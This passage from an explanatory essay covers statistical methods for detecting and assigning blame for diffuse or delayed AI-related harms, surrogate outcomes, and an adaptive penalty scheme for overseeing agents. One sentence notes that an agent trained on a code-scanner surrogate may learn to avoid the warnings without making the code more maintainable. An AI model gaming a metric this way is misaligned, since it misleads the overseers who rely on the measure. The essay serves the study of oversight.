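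The formula also helps explain why the evidence on colonoscopy software is unsettled. A study needs about 840 procedures in each period to detect a drop of 6 percentage points, like the one in Poland, and the Polish study had nearly that many. Detecting a drop of 1.1 points, like the one among experienced doctors in Norway, would take about 26,500 procedures in each period, more than five times as many as the whole Norwegian study had.

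The same difficulty arises in studies of how chatbots affect their users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. By the end, heavier users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and spent less time with other people, whichever mode and conversation type they were assigned.

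But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused heavy use instead of the other way round. The experiment also couldn't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one. Each of the three text and voice groups had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take 40,000 people per group.

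Better measurements can reduce these numbers. If people's loneliness scores before the experiment correlate at 0.8 with their scores afterwards, adjusting for the first score removes 64% of the variance. The experiment then needs 36% as many people.

Not knowing which harm to look for increases the amount of data needed. Researchers who test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening the threshold to prevent this raises the 16 in the formula to about 30, so each group has to be nearly twice as large.

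### When there is nobody left to compare

A comparison needs people whom the system doesn't affect. If every hospital in a country adopts the same software, researchers can compare results before and after, but they can't easily separate the software's effect from other changes during the same period.

The comparison can fail even when many people never use the system. Suppose 10% of job applications lead to an interview. Then half of all applicants start using AI to send ten times as many applications, and overwhelmed employers interview only 2% of applicants in either group. A study that compares users with non-users will find no difference, although the tool has made it much harder for both groups to get an interview.

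Companies can prevent some of this by releasing a product in stages, in random order. If applicants in different towns compete for different jobs, researchers can compare towns that have the tool with towns that don't yet. The price is a larger study, because people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people studied in each town and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the study needs 11 times as many people. Even then, it misses effects that cross town boundaries, such as a change in what national employers expect.

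Staged release also has to begin before everyone has the product. Once everyone has it, researchers can ask some people to stop using it, but that measures the effect of stopping. A doctor who gives up the software for a month may not recover the skills of a doctor who never had it.

### When many agents cause one harm

Suppose a hundred similar AI systems together raise the rate of an illness from 1% to 2%, each contributing equally. Researchers would need about 2,400 people per group to detect the combined effect, but about 16 million per group to detect one system's contribution. They might therefore prove that the industry is doing harm without being able to prove that any one company is.

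Even perfect measurements don't settle who is to blame. Suppose three plants pour solvent into the same aquifer, and the well becomes unusable if the total reaches 80 litres. Plant A pours 60 litres, and B and C pour 30 each. Under the usual legal test, an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Without A, the total would be 60 litres and the well would be fine, so A counts as a cause. Without B or C, the total would still be 90, so neither of them does. If all three plants had poured 60 litres, none of them would count as a cause.

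*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure that avoids this. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on that act. Nothing has to change for A, so its responsibility is 1. For B, one fact has to change (C doesn't pour), so its responsibility is 1/2.

These degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1, so we can't use them to divide a bill, but we can use the Shapley value from game theory. It considers the six possible orders in which the plants could pour, one after another, and in each order assigns the whole harm to the plant whose load takes the total past the limit. That plant is A in four of the orders, B in one and C in one.

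| Rule | A (60 litres) | B (30 litres) | C (30 litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the well be fine without this plant? | Yes | No | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Share of the solvent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last rule resembles one the California Supreme Court used in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The drug DES had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had made it, and the daughters often couldn't identify whose product their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. This seems a sensible model for diffuse harm from AI systems, as long as somebody keeps records of how much each system does.

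An agent can decide whether to pour without any of these rules. Suppose a hundred plants each pour one load, and the aquifer's limit is equally likely to be any number of loads from 1 to 100. Exceeding the limit does harm worth 500. Each load then has a 1% chance of causing the damage, so its expected harm is 5, more than the cost of haulage. Blame is also simpler to assign if all hundred agents are copies of one model, because the model's developer can change what they all do at once, and without their loads the well would be fine.

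### Early signs of a late harm

Harm can build up during the year it takes to get each result, so the manager might use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later one. Suppose solvent on its way to the well reaches a probe in the soil after eight weeks. If the manager stops pouring at the first positive reading, he avoids 44 weekly pours, with an expected harm of 220, compared with waiting for the well.

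Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave a condition for when this works. Let Z be the action, S the surrogate and T the later outcome. The surrogate must help to predict T, and once S is known, the action must carry no further information about T:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For the probe, this means that a load with a clean soil reading should be equally safe for the well whether the agent poured it or hauled it away. If some solvent bypasses the probe through a crack, poured loads with clean readings will contaminate the well more often than hauled loads. The condition then fails, and the probe makes pouring look safer than it is.

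The best-known failure of this kind involved heart drugs. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats, in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the drugs on patients whose extra beats they had suppressed. Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

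The drugs improved patients' heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%. About 380 patients per group are enough to detect a difference that large. Doctors had not noticed the harm because they were monitoring heartbeats, and because some heart patients die anyway, so they could not attribute any single death to the drugs.

Using several surrogates makes it less likely that a harm will bypass them all. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine them:

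1. Take older data that include both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements.
2. Run a new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome for each participant, and compare the average prediction between the groups.

Suppose records from other sites show that a well becomes contaminated 60% of the time after a positive soil reading and 1% of the time after a negative one. In a new trial, the reading is positive after 15% of pours and 1% of hauls. The predicted contamination rates are 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 1% = 9.9% for pouring and 1.6% for hauling. The manager can estimate this difference of about 8 percentage points in eight weeks.

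Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

The method requires that the surrogates together satisfy Prentice's condition and that their old relationship with the outcome still hold in the new setting. The second requirement is a particular problem for new technology. For example, a software company might use warnings from a code scanner to predict how many hours of maintenance AI-written code will need, based on its records of human-written code. But if nobody on the team understands the AI's code, each warning may take longer to deal with. A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome once developers train an agent to improve it, because the agent may learn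 to avoid the warnings without making the code any easier to maintain.

### A penalty that adjusts to observed losses

If losses do eventually become visible, an agent can use them to decide how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati call their method, the descendant of attainable utility preservation described earlier, Calibrated Collective Oversight. Its penalty weight λ changes after every action:

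λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and an action without a loss lowers it by 0.005. So 19 safe actions cancel one bad one, which matches the target of one loss in 20.

Adding up all the adjustments over n rounds shows that the average loss exceeds α by (λₙ − λ₀) ÷ (ηn), where λ₀ is the starting weight and λₙ is the weight after n rounds. The average can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. But at some threshold λ̄ the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, and the agent always chooses the cautious baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. From there λ can only fall. If it starts no more than one adjustment above the threshold, this gives

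average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ n

A delay of up to D rounds adds D ÷ n to this bound. Suppose (λ̄ − λ₀)/η is 10 and the agent acts 1,000 times.

| Longest delay | Most the average loss can exceed the target | Highest average loss with a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 6.1% |
| 365 rounds | 0.376 | 42.6% |

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. With the longer delay, bringing the excess down to 0.011 takes about 34,000 rounds, or about 94 years for an agent that acts once a day.

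In the text-adventure test described earlier, λ started at zero, and the loss counted only violations beyond those in the least harmful option available. The full results cover a looser target, an agent that was always cautious, and the highest value that λ reached.

| Rule | Avoidable violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the least harmful option | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
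| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. The 5% target reduced the reward more, and runs of 100 steps may have been too short to reach it. These good results come from a favourable setting, because a separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the game's violations immediately.

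Errors in the observed losses matter less if they are random and average out to zero, because their effect then shrinks over the rounds. Errors that all go in one direction can add a permanent excess, and overlooked harms are errors of this kind. If only one harm in ten is discovered and the controller records the other nine as safe, it will keep the *observed* rate near 5%, which allows a true rate of up to 50%.

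If no harm ever comes to light, the guarantee no longer applies. With the settings above, λ falls by 0.005 after every apparently safe action, so if it starts at zero, it reaches −5 after 1,000 rounds. A negative λ turns the penalty into a reward for departing from the cautious option. Overman and Bayati also use a version that stops λ at zero, which prevents this but leaves the agent with no penalty. Leaving λ unchanged until each result arrives would be safer at the plant, although if λ started too low, it would stay too low.

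Even with perfect feedback, the method is poorly suited to very rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With no delay and the same ratio of 10, the excess term is 11/n. If the acceptable rate is one in a million, the agent has to act 11 million times before the excess term falls to that rate. For harms this rare, they recommend monitoring each action as well.
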